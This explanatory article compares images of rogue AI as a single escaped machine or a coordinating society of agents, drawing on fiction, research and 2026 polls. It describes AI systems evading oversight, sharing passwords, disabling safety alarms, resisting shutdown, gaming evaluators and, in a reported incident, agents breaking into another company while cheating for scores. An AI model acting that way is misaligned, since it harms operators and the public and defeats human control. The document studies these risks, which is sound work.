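# Public images of rogue AI as one unrestrained machine or an organised society of AIs, and their effect on thinking about risk

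## What "rogue AI" means and how the two pictures differ

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, who do not effectively stop it. The worry is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Many people imagine a rogue AI as one powerful machine that slips its controls. Researchers also study the danger that many AI systems could communicate, divide up work and together do something nobody asked them to do.

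Two invented cases show the contrast. Both end with a region losing its electricity for a week.

In the case of the escaped machine, a power company puts one very capable AI system in charge of its whole grid and tells it to keep costs down. The engineers sometimes override the system's decisions, and each override costs money. So the system moves itself to a computer outside the company, changes the passwords to the control room and cuts supply to the districts that are most expensive to serve. These steps are all part of a single plan, and the engineers need a week to get back in.

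In the swarm picture, the same company runs its grid with several thousand AI agents, each meant to work separately on a small job such as forecasting demand, scheduling repairs or buying power. One agent leaves a note in a shared folder, others answer, and soon they are sharing passwords and ways around the safety checks that delay their work. Repair agents switch off some alarms that keep interrupting them. Purchasing agents, getting no alarms, overload the lines and cause a blackout that no agent planned. The engineers shut down every agent they can trace, but the ones they miss keep undoing the repairs, and the power stays off for a week.

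### The basic terms

An AI model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. An AI system is one or more models together with whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. An instance is one running copy of a model. When a thousand people talk to the same chatbot at once, they are using one model and, in effect, a thousand instances of it.

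An AI society consists of many AI systems that communicate and divide work under shared rules, incentives or habits, with or without a common goal. A swarm is a large group of agents that coordinate by exchanging messages, without a central manager. The grid agents are both a swarm and a small AI society, while a market in which rival firms' agents trade with each other would be an AI society but not a swarm. In the single-mind picture, by contrast, the danger is one general AI with one will and no effective check on it.

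Two further terms describe ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither is part of the definition of rogue AI, because even a fairly limited program can defy its owners, though it will usually achieve little.

A rogue AI system is both misaligned and out of control, two failures that can also occur separately. A system is misaligned when what it pursues differs from what its developers or users intend. It is out of control when no one can stop or correct it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, and that a misaligned one may also stay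 under control if the safeguards are good enough. For example, a trading program with a warped goal is misaligned but not rogue if its owners can unplug its computer and do so.

In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. This definition includes a machine that obeys a genocidal owner, which a test based on disobedience would exclude. It excludes the blackout, because the harm is only regional.

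In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control scenario" for severe cases, in which "one or more" general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Neither blackout meets that definition, because the engineers recover the grid. On a finer grading cited by Uuk and colleagues, the blackouts would count as "bounded" loss of control (severe but reversible), which falls between "deviation" (mild and easily reversed) and "strict" loss of control (severe and lasting).

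### Five ways in which accounts differ

The two blackouts differ most visibly in the number of machines, but accounts of AI turning against people vary in at least four other ways.

| Dimension | The escaped machine | The swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | One | Several thousand |
| Motive | Indifference: the system cuts costs, and people are in the way | Dogged pursuit of many small tasks |
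| Organisation | One plan, one decision-maker | Messages in a shared folder, no manager |
| Speed | Hours | Weeks of unnoticed build-up, then sudden failure |
| Human part | The company gave one system the whole grid and a careless instruction | The company left a channel open and watched agents singly, never as a group |

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a longer list of seven dimensions, one of which is whether there is one agent or several. Chin also observes that people commonly think of AI risk in terms of one independent tool or agent. The essayist Beren made a similar complaint in January 2026, that most discussion, at least until recently, assumed one AI would end up controlling everything. Both claims are informed impressions of the literature rather than counts. Beren adds that "many" AIs could mean anything from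 a handful that hold each other in a rough balance, as great powers do, to an enormous population competing in something closer to an economy or an ecosystem.

The number of AIs does not determine how they are organised. Ten thousand agents can take orders from one coordinator, trade with each other, swap messages or have no contact. Interaction between AI systems can lead to collusion or miscoordination. Collusion is cooperation that serves the systems or their tasks against the intentions of the people in charge. Miscoordination happens when systems share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. Both occur in the grid swarm, where the agents collude over passwords and then black out the region because the purchasing agents did not know what the repair agents had done.

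Accounts of rogue AI range in speed from a takeover within hours to a drift over years. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The gradual kind may not involve an AI escaping. Bengio and colleagues distinguish "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human oversight no longer means much, from "active" loss of control, in which systems work around their overseers. The word "rogue" fits the passive kind badly, because every system involved may be doing what its owner asked.

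Humans have a role in every version, whether as victims or as the people who cause the harm. Bengio thought in 2023 that the fastest route to a rogue AI would be for someone to build one deliberately to cause destruction. Bengio and colleagues add people who want humans to have less control over AI, and people who grow attached to a system and want to free it from its restrictions. More ordinary motives may matter as much. For example, a company that fears its rivals may give agents wide permissions because checking their work is slow.

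These dimensions can combine in any way. A single machine can gain influence over a decade, and a swarm can do damage in an afternoon, so we can infer little about one row of the table from evidence about another. For example, if many agents took part in an incident, we cannot conclude from that alone that they had a common purpose.

### Malice, indifference and persistence

Popular and technical accounts differ most on motive. A malicious system aims to cause harm, while an indifferent one pursues some other aim and harms people as a side effect or as a means. Film villains such as Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films, tend to be malicious. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report that drew on several years of work with researchers on superintelligence, Eden (2016) found that nearly all the careful accounts rejected the idea of a malicious machine and presented an indifferent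 one as the concern.

Eden explains indifference by comparing it to the way people treat other species. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it, and road builders who destroy an anthill have nothing against ants. The standard machine example, which Eden takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories, and it harms people only because they are made of material it can use.

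The reasoning behind the paperclip example applies to almost any goal. A capable system pursuing a goal over a long period will do better if it has more resources, keeps running and meets no interference, so acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and resisting correction are all useful steps. Uuk and colleagues call this power-seeking and stress that it need not involve political ambition. The argument applies only to systems that pursue goals with some consistency, and experiments are needed to find out how far a given AI does so.

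It also requires that the goal be a bad fit for what people wanted, which can happen without any hostility in at least two ways. In one, developers reward a stand-in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In the other, the reward is sound but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

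Dogged pursuit of a task resembles indifference, except that people did set the goal, and the system breaks limits to reach it. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this kind of explanation for the break-in: the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and they were trying to cheat their way to a better score.

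Distinguishing malice from indifference affects both which objections work and which warning signs people look for. Showing that machines cannot hate answers the films but not the paperclip argument, which doesn't depend on hatred. Someone who expects malice will look for hostility and be reassured by a courteous, hard-working system. Under the indifference account, courtesy is no evidence either way.

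The distinction has weak spots, though. Eden dismisses the malicious machine as anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to non-human things. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar charge against the indifferent machine. In *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, Stone (2025) reports his view that people who expect AI to pursue its goals whatever the consequences are projecting the values of Silicon Valley founders onto it. This may well explain why the idea appeals to some of the people who hold it, but it does not show which step of the reasoning about resources and shutdown is wrong.

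Eden's argument that human traits would not arise spontaneously in a machine is harder to apply to today's language models, which can learn those traits from human writing, villains included. According to Bengio and colleagues, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, though no one had intended it to. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell suggested to Stone that models may be role-playing the rogue AIs in their training data, and asked what difference that would make to the outcome. It may make little difference to the person affected, but it matters a good deal to a developer trying to prevent the next case, because imitation of stories and a badly chosen reward need different fixes.

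Malice can also come from people. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort imagined AI catastrophes that kill nearly everyone by who intended the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. Only one of these five categories involves an AI that intends to kill, and that AI need not hate people, because it could kill them as a step towards another goal.

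### One model, many instances

Counting the systems is harder than it appears from the table, because a single escaped machine could copy itself. According to Bengio, one advantage computers have over brains is that an AI system can replicate itself on any number of computers it can reach and then pool what all the copies learn. The result could be one rogue AI or ten thousand, depending on whether each copy counts as a separate system.

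All instances of a model share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so they start with the same tendencies and are liable to make the same mistakes. But each instance has its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far, and two instances with different tasks can obstruct each other. This happened in July 2026, when one internal model was behind most of the activity but its agents got in the way of one another's work. OpenAI describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) still used the phrase "rogue AI incident", so the press now applies the term to both groups and lone machines.

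The two pictures differ mainly in whether the instances pursue one goal and how freely information passes between them. Ten thousand copies of a model with a common goal and a common memory are close to the single-mind picture, even if they run on many computers. If the copies have separate tasks and communicate through a patchy message board, they are an AI society, even though there is only one model. Different companies' models could also coordinate so tightly that they behaved like a single actor. The distinction affects how the AIs can be stopped. Shutting down one instance leaves the others running. Withdrawing the model stops every copy that depends on the developer's computers, but not copies that have escaped or other models in a mixed group.

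### Why neither picture settles the danger

"Unrestrained" can mean that a system has no scruples of its own or that nobody can stop it. A system can lack both kinds of restraint and still be nearly harmless because it can do so little. According to Bengio and colleagues, a serious loss of control would require three things: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that provides the opportunity. They break the setting down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Both blackouts depended heavily on the setting. Without a route to the grid's controls, the escaped machine would have been only a nuisance on a rented computer, and the swarm would have produced only a folder of odd notes.

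Organisation is also a poor measure of danger. Developers build groups of agents that talk to each other so that they can divide up large jobs, and most of this cooperation is what the owners want. Organisation adds to the danger when it lets agents combine abilities or access that no single agent has, as the grid agents did with their passwords. It can also reduce the danger if some agents are watching the others.

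Beren argues that the outcome in a world of many AIs depends on the balance between attack and defence and on the share of AIs that are aligned. If attack is much easier than defence, a single misaligned AGI could do immense damage or even take over, whatever the others do. If defence can keep up, the other AIs can contain a rogue system and shut it down, provided enough of them are aligned, much as societies live with some criminals. Beren does not expect the aligned share to stay fixed, since competition may favour the AIs that spend least effort on human interests. The essay is openly speculative, and nobody has yet measured either the balance or the share in such a world.

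## What films, novels and news coverage show

People who write about AI often blame fiction for the fear of a lone machine. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), a catalogue of real and imagined breakdowns, says most shows about AI failure share one plot, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. In an opinion piece for Asia Times, Jan Krikke traces Western fears of runaway AI to the "single supercomputer" of the film *WarGames* (1983) and to Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984). Forecasters have used a similar image. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) complain that for decades people have pictured the singularity, a hypothetical leap in machine intelligence, as "a single, titanic mind".

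These are impressions, and they combine the claim that AIs in fiction are usually dangerous with the claim that the dangerous ones usually act alone. Researchers have measured how often fictional AIs are dangerous several times, with very different results. They have barely studied whether the dangerous ones act alone, so the best evidence on that comes from the stories themselves.

### Ten stories compared

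The ten well-known stories in this table make a deliberately varied selection, which cannot show how common each kind is.

| Story | Number of AIs | Motive | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (play, 1920) | A worldwide workforce | Revolt against servitude | A union with a central committee |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (short story, 1950) | Four | Humanity's welfare, as the machines judge it | Each plans one region's economy |
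| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (film, 1968) | One on the ship, with a twin on Earth | Completing the mission and avoiding disconnection | HAL acts alone |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (film, 1970) | Two, which join | Ending war by ruling the world | One plan, once they have joined |
| *WarGames* (film, 1983) | One | Winning a game | The computer acts alone |
| *The Terminator* (film, 1984) | One commander and an army | Self-preservation | Orders from the top |
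| *The Matrix* and its sequels (films, 1999–2003) | Many machines and programs | Survival and energy | Ranks, jobs and a black market |
| *Prey* (novel, 2002) | Clouds of microscopic machines | Hunting behaviour in their code | Simple rules, no leader |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (television, 2004–2009) | A dozen models, many copies of most | Hatred of their makers, and religion | Votes, then civil war |
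| *Her* (film, 2013) | Thousands | Curiosity | Private conversations among the AIs |

HAL, the computer that runs the spacecraft in *2001*, has orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who are awake. When they plan to disconnect it, HAL kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, and locks the other out of the ship. Its reasons resemble those in the technical account of power-seeking. Eden, who objected to the usual malevolent film AI, counted *2001* among the subtler and more rational portrayals. HAL is also less solitary than its reputation suggests. Mission control runs another instance of the same model on Earth, and the astronauts grow more suspicious of HAL when that instance contradicts its diagnosis of a fault.

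In *WarGames*, the US military puts a computer in charge of launching missiles because too many human crews refused to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager who thinks he has found an unreleased game starts a simulated nuclear war. The computer has no desire to survive, but it keeps trying to win the war with real weapons. Krikke, a critic of rogue AI stories, remembers the computer calmly heading for war because it had calculated that mutual annihilation was the winning move. The film is less bleak than that: the computer plays out every version of the war, finds no winner and stops.

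Stories about groups of artificial beings are at least as old as stories about lone machines. Cave and Dihal (2018) suggest in *The automaton chronicles* that the oldest known story of something like AI is in the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus makes a group of golden handmaidens to help in his forge. Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", is about an industrial workforce. Its robots organise across borders, declare humanity their enemy and kill everyone except one builder. Before the revolt, the factory's director plans to prevent one by replacing universal robots with national ones, with different colours and languages, so that they will hate each other and never unite. The play depicted collusion between machines, and a plan to prevent it, a century before there were AI agents.

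The robots in *R.U.R.* revolt over a grievance, whereas HAL is pursuing its mission and the *WarGames* computer is playing a game. In a chapter quoted in Resenha Crítica's review of the book *AI Narratives*, Dihal argues that uprising stories rework much older accounts of intelligent people used as tools, and are not really about technology. If Dihal is right, a story about a robot revolt is weak evidence of how its author expected machines to behave, because the author may have had human servants or slaves in mind.

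In Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a company builds microscopic machines to fly together as a camera, programs them to behave like hunting predators, and loses control of them in the Nevada desert. The machines have no grievance and make no speeches, and no single one is clever or has a plan. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *When three robots are better than one* (2018) explains how such machines can work together, using the simpler case of several small robots pushing a box. Each robot pushes harder if its side of the box lags behind and eases off if its side gets ahead. The robots don't need to exchange messages or know how many others there are, because the position of the box gives each enough information. Roboticists call groups of simple, identical machines like these "swarms". The grid agents described earlier are a different sort of swarm, since each can read, write and plan.

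### Many bodies, one will

Skynet is the hardest case to classify by number. It begins as one defence network, decides that people threaten it, starts a nuclear war and then builds an army to hunt the survivors. The audience mostly sees the army, but the soldiers don't negotiate, disagree or choose targets for reasons of their own. In the extended version of *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed Terminator explains that Skynet switches off its soldiers' ability to learn before sending them out alone. Skynet evidently sees a society of machines as a risk. Classified by organisation rather than number, *The Terminator* belongs with the single-mind stories.

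Fiction often shows one mind controlling many robots. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a central AI called VIKI takes over a city through the household robots it controls. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", identical robots directed by one distant brain smother humanity with care. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* gives both the same goal as Colossus, to end human conflict. All three are well-meaning tyrants, so a single machine in fiction is not always malicious. Nor does a story with many robots always depict a society, since one mind may control them all.

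Colossus starts with two rival machines and ends with one. The United States hands its nuclear arsenal to a computer, which soon announces that "there is another system", a Soviet machine called Guardian. The two ask for a connection, exchange mathematics and develop a language that their makers cannot follow. When the leaders cut the line, both computers launch missiles until they get it back. The machines then merge, though viewers might have expected them to hold each other in check as the two hostile states had done. By the end a single voice tells the world, "I bring you peace." A researcher who recorded a single number of AIs for the film would miss this change.

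The *Matrix* sequels move from a society of machines to a lone rogue. Agent Smith, a program that once policed the simulated world in which the machines keep people, breaks free of its duties and starts to overwrite humans and other programs with copies of itself. The machines cannot stop it, so they make a truce with the human hero, who fights Smith on behalf of both sides. This is one of the few popular stories in which other AIs have their own reasons for wanting a rogue AI contained.

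Science fiction has also long featured hive minds, groups whose members share one consciousness. In *One of Us!*, Phillips (2026) traces them from the body snatchers of 1950s horror to the Borg, the part-machine conquerors of *Star Trek*. Most are aliens or altered humans rather than AIs. Wikipedia's *Group mind (science fiction)* distinguishes hive minds controlled by a central brain or queen from those whose members decide roughly as equals, such as the packs of dog-like Tines in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A hive controlled by a queen is still an image of a single mind, though it has many bodies. People who have seen many identical enemies acting in unison may still have seen very few AI societies whose members want different things.

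### Jobs, votes and markets

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" may be the clearest early story about AIs with an economic role. Four Machines plan production for the four regions of the world, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small errors appear, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making these errors deliberately, to ease members of an anti-Machine movement out of influential jobs. They have concluded that humanity would suffer if anyone dismantled them. Nobody is badly hurt, and Calvin approves. This resembles passive loss of control, except that the Machines also steer people deliberately and without telling them.

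In *Battlestar Galactica*, the rebel machines, called Cylons, govern themselves by vote. Each model exists in many copies but casts a single vote on important questions. The system breaks down over a plan to make the Cylons' living fighter craft less intelligent after the craft refuse to attack. One copy votes against the rest of her model, which had never happened before, and the dispute becomes a civil war. The plot dramatises the real question of whether copies of one AI model will keep agreeing once they have had different experiences.

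In the *Matrix* sequels, programs have jobs, and those without a purpose face deletion. A program that manages recycling at a power plant bargains with an underworld dealer to smuggle his daughter to safety because she has no function. In *Her*, thousands of people fall for AI assistants that turn out to be talking to each other. The assistants improve themselves together and then leave peacefully, and their owners cannot stop them. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* lists this among the least apocalyptic failures in fiction, but it still involves many AIs that coordinate out of human sight and stop doing what their owners bought them for.

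Novelists have gone further in imagining divisions among AIs. The AIs in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* books have broken away from human control and split into factions that disagree about whether to keep humanity alive. In Iain M. Banks's *Excession* (1996), benevolent AIs run an advanced civilisation and their society otherwise works well, but a few of them conspire to start a war they think is justified, hiding the plan from the other AIs as well as from people.

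Such stories exist, but nobody appears to have counted how often popular works show AIs trading, dividing work or governing themselves. In the screen examples above, the institutions are mostly background to a war or a romance, likely because they are hard to dramatise. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the newsletter Stat Significant, calls the Entity, the formless AI villain of the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, dull because it has a master plan and no charisma. Ten thousand AI purchasing agents with neither would be even harder to make interesting on screen.

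### How often the AI is dangerous

AI characters in films are villains about half the time, a share that has barely changed in seventy years, according to an analysis by Stat Significant. This does not support the title of a 2025 video by DW, the German broadcaster, *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies*. Stat Significant trained a model to read more than 24,000 plot summaries on Wikipedia, decide whether each film had an AI character and classify that character as friend or foe. AI characters appeared in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade, after increases in the 1980s and from the 2010s. The article does not report how often the model classified films correctly, so "about half" is a rough figure.

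For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, recall each decision and invent alternatives. The list contained 824 films, television series, novels and science books. People then judged which options they would want a machine to take in a smaller test set of 51 questions. The fictional AIs' own choices matched those judgements only 21.2% of the time.

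In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) examined 134 films rated above 5 on the film database IMDb and tagged 108 distinct robots by appearance, intelligence and behaviour. Of the 59 robots that were servants or assistants, 49 stayed loyal to their owners.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each team counted something different. A loyal robot butler counts towards the 49 even if a killer computer dominates the same film. Sermanet and colleagues looked at moments of decision, which writers tend to fill with bad choices because a story needs trouble. Their model also worked from memory and got some plots wrong. For example, it described Skynet as attacking to preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet is protecting itself. Sermanet and colleagues accept such errors because they wanted hard dilemmas for testing real AI systems,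 and those dilemmas don't need to match the films. However, the errors make their results a poor basis for claims about what films contain. Of the three results, Stat Significant's figure is the closest to a measure of how often a film's AI is the enemy.

Sorting stories by theme avoids forcing them into friend or foe. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, describes a book by Nadine Hammele that groups AI films under those three headings. The most influential scheme is that of Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, who surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and arranged what they found in four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear:

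| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

In each pair, the hope can turn into the fear when people lose control of the machines. A government that builds AI soldiers hopes for dominance but faces an uprising if it loses control of them. Rogue AI, in the sense used here, falls mainly under uprising, one of the four recurring fears. A film such as *Her* belongs at least as much under gratification and alienation. The scheme doesn't sort stories by the number of machines, so an uprising could come from a single machine such as Skynet or from Čapek's union of robots.

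### How often the AI is alone

No published study seems to have coded a large set of films or books by whether they show one AI or many. The closest is *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025), which analysed IMDb synopses of 113 films about robots or AI. Software split the synopses into short segments and sorted these into six groups by similar vocabulary. The researchers then named the groups and arranged them on a map. One axis runs from AI that helps humanity to AI that harms it, and the other from "individual" to "system".

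The largest group, "antagonist", made up 27% of the classified text and consisted mainly of the *Terminator* films, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. Peiro and colleagues place it in the individual, hostile corner of the map. "Support", mostly *Star Wars*, made up 22%. "Rule", centred on the *Matrix* trilogy, made up 12%, and "institution" made up 8%. On a quick reading, this seems to confirm that hostile AI is more often an individual than a system.

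The axis that Peiro and colleagues use doesn't measure whether the danger comes from one AI or several. The percentages are shares of text, so a franchise with long synopses counts for more than a single film with a short one. The words that define the antagonist group include "grab", "door", "shoot", "gun" and "truck", which identify chase scenes better than they identify a type of AI. Nor does "system" mean many AIs, since the institution group contains *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *2001*, three standard examples of a lone computer. They are there because their synopses are full of presidents, governments and military projects. Peiro and colleagues were studying how films represent AI politically, and for that purpose it makes sense to put a computer that runs a country's defences among the institutions.

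Of the 108 robots in Saffari and colleagues' list, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of those could interact with people at close to human level. A body with a face encourages viewers to think of one person with one mind, but the humanoid count doesn't measure how many robots act together. The list also counts a whole population as one entry when its members are alike, as with "Hosts", "Synths", "Mechas" and "Robotic Bees". In all, 23 of the 108 entries have plural names or list several robots. The *Terminator* series has six entries, while all the machines of *The Matrix* share one. Treating the 108 entries as 108 solitary characters would therefore hide most of the collectives.

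Saffari and colleagues point out gaps in the sample. Nearly all the films are in English, most come from the United States and Western Europe, and Japanese animation is largely missing. About a third date from the five years before the study, and fewer than 6% from before 1980. The results therefore describe the recent Western films that people still watch.

To test whether fiction favours a single rogue AI over a society of them, coders would need to record how many machines each story has, whether they communicate, whether they can disagree, who gives the orders and whether any of this changes during the plot. Two people would have to code each film separately, since they could easily classify Skynet or Colossus differently. Until someone does this, the claim that fiction favours a single AI is plausible for blockbuster films but untested for other fiction.

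### News coverage

Newspapers have covered AI more favourably than films have, at least in the older studies. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles, ending in 2016. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that they found coverage consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, and cites a separate analysis that found no support for the idea that news about AI is negative. Fast and Horvitz did find that worries about losing control of AI had grown in the later years. Coverage could still have been optimistic on average if most articles were about new products and medical uses.

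These studies cover the press before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when AI was a much smaller subject. They do not show the tone of coverage in 2025 or 2026, after years of lawsuits, warnings from laboratory heads and actual break-ins by AI agents. They also measured sentiment, and an article can be negative about AI because of unemployment, bias or cheating in schools without mentioning rogue machines.

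Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) write in *Position*, an argument against inflated claims about AGI, that media portrayals have tended towards science-fiction images of robots that threaten mankind. They mention this as background and give no count. Editors may choose such pictures because a robot's face is recognisable at a glance, while several thousand programs exchanging text files have no obvious visual form. If so, illustrations would favour the single figure even when the article is about a group, but this is a guess about editors' habits.

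News headlines, unlike films, can leave unclear how many AIs they refer to. "AI" takes a singular verb, so "rogue AI" could mean one program or ten thousand. A reader who saw only *Fortune*'s phrase "rogue AI incident" could not have known that the subject was a swarm. Researchers who count words in headlines would need to read the articles to find out how many systems were involved.

### Common images and actual beliefs

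All these methods describe what is on the page or screen. Finding out what audiences make of it takes surveys and experiments. Exposure is wide. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. But people who have seen a film may not believe it, and studios may make such films because the public was already uneasy.

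Counts also give every work equal weight, though some reach far more people than others. One film can matter more than a hundred others, as *WarGames* did after President Reagan watched it. In 2020 a search for "artificial intelligence" on IMDb returned 735 titles, according to Kurpicz-Briki, and most people could name only a few of them. Popularity also does not show which parts of a film people took seriously. Someone who has watched *The Terminator* five times may expect a war with machines or may just enjoy the car chases.

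## What opinion polls say people fear

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI threatening humanity, and even more worry about what people will do with it. Several polling organisations asked about these dangers in September and October 2026. By then OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and industry leaders had called for a slowdown. The polls mostly measured how many people worry and recorded little about what they imagine happening.

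### The polls of autumn 2026

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Of those polled, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

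Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's headline figure, which combines the first three groups. Without the "moderate" group, the total would be 37%. Both totals are accurate, but one person may use "moderate" for a one-in-three chance and another for one in a thousand.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and that even more worried about people misusing them. CBS News and the polling company YouGov asked 2,051 adults about each risk separately on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

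In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 12% had no opinion.

At least 40% of adults were therefore concerned about human survival but did not pick autonomous agents as the greater worry. Some of them may have been thinking of misuse in both answers, since a question about AI systems threatening survival also covers a terrorist who designs a plague with a chatbot's help. The share of people who fear rogue AI could therefore be lower than 73%. It could also be higher than 33%, because someone who feared both dangers still had to pick one.

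The latest of these polls is by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace about right and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. People who want AI kept under human control may not expect that control to be lost.

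### What changed after the summer

To find out whether the summer changed people's minds, we need questions that the same pollster asked before and after it, and there are few of these. Our World in Data notes that most surveys on AI cover a single point in time, and that comparable figures over long periods are rare.

The available before-and-after comparisons mostly show small changes. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. It found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. In a sample of that size, a three-point rise could easily be chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell from 55% in March to 53% in September.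 Because that question is about daily life, it could miss a growing fear of catastrophe.

Concern had risen well before the summer. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier.

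Results changed less in other poll series. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. In June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited, and a year later 52% were.

YouGov has the longest series of poll results on extinction. It asks how concerned people are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 US adults were at least somewhat concerned. It found 43% that November. In a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, the share was 36%.

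By September 2026, liberals had become more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. As recently as October 2025, Clearer Thinking had found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI.

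The summer's incidents and September's warnings may have made liberals more worried, but timing alone cannot establish that. The comparison starts in 2023, so anything that happened over those three years could have contributed, including fears about jobs and anger over data centres. Conservatives were no more worried than in 2023, despite the same summer's incidents. President Trump had played down the danger, which may have made some people less worried and others more.

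In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, but people who were already worried may pay more attention to such stories, so this does not show that the news caused their worry. Researchers could test this better by interviewing the same people before and after an incident and comparing those who heard about it with those who did not. An even better test would be to show a news report to a random half of a sample.

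Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to the first of these designs. It reports on 1,241 people interviewed in both February–March and June–July. The share of the full sample expecting AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a real shift in opinion. But interviewing ended on 19 July, too early to capture any effect of September's warnings.

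### How wording changes the answer

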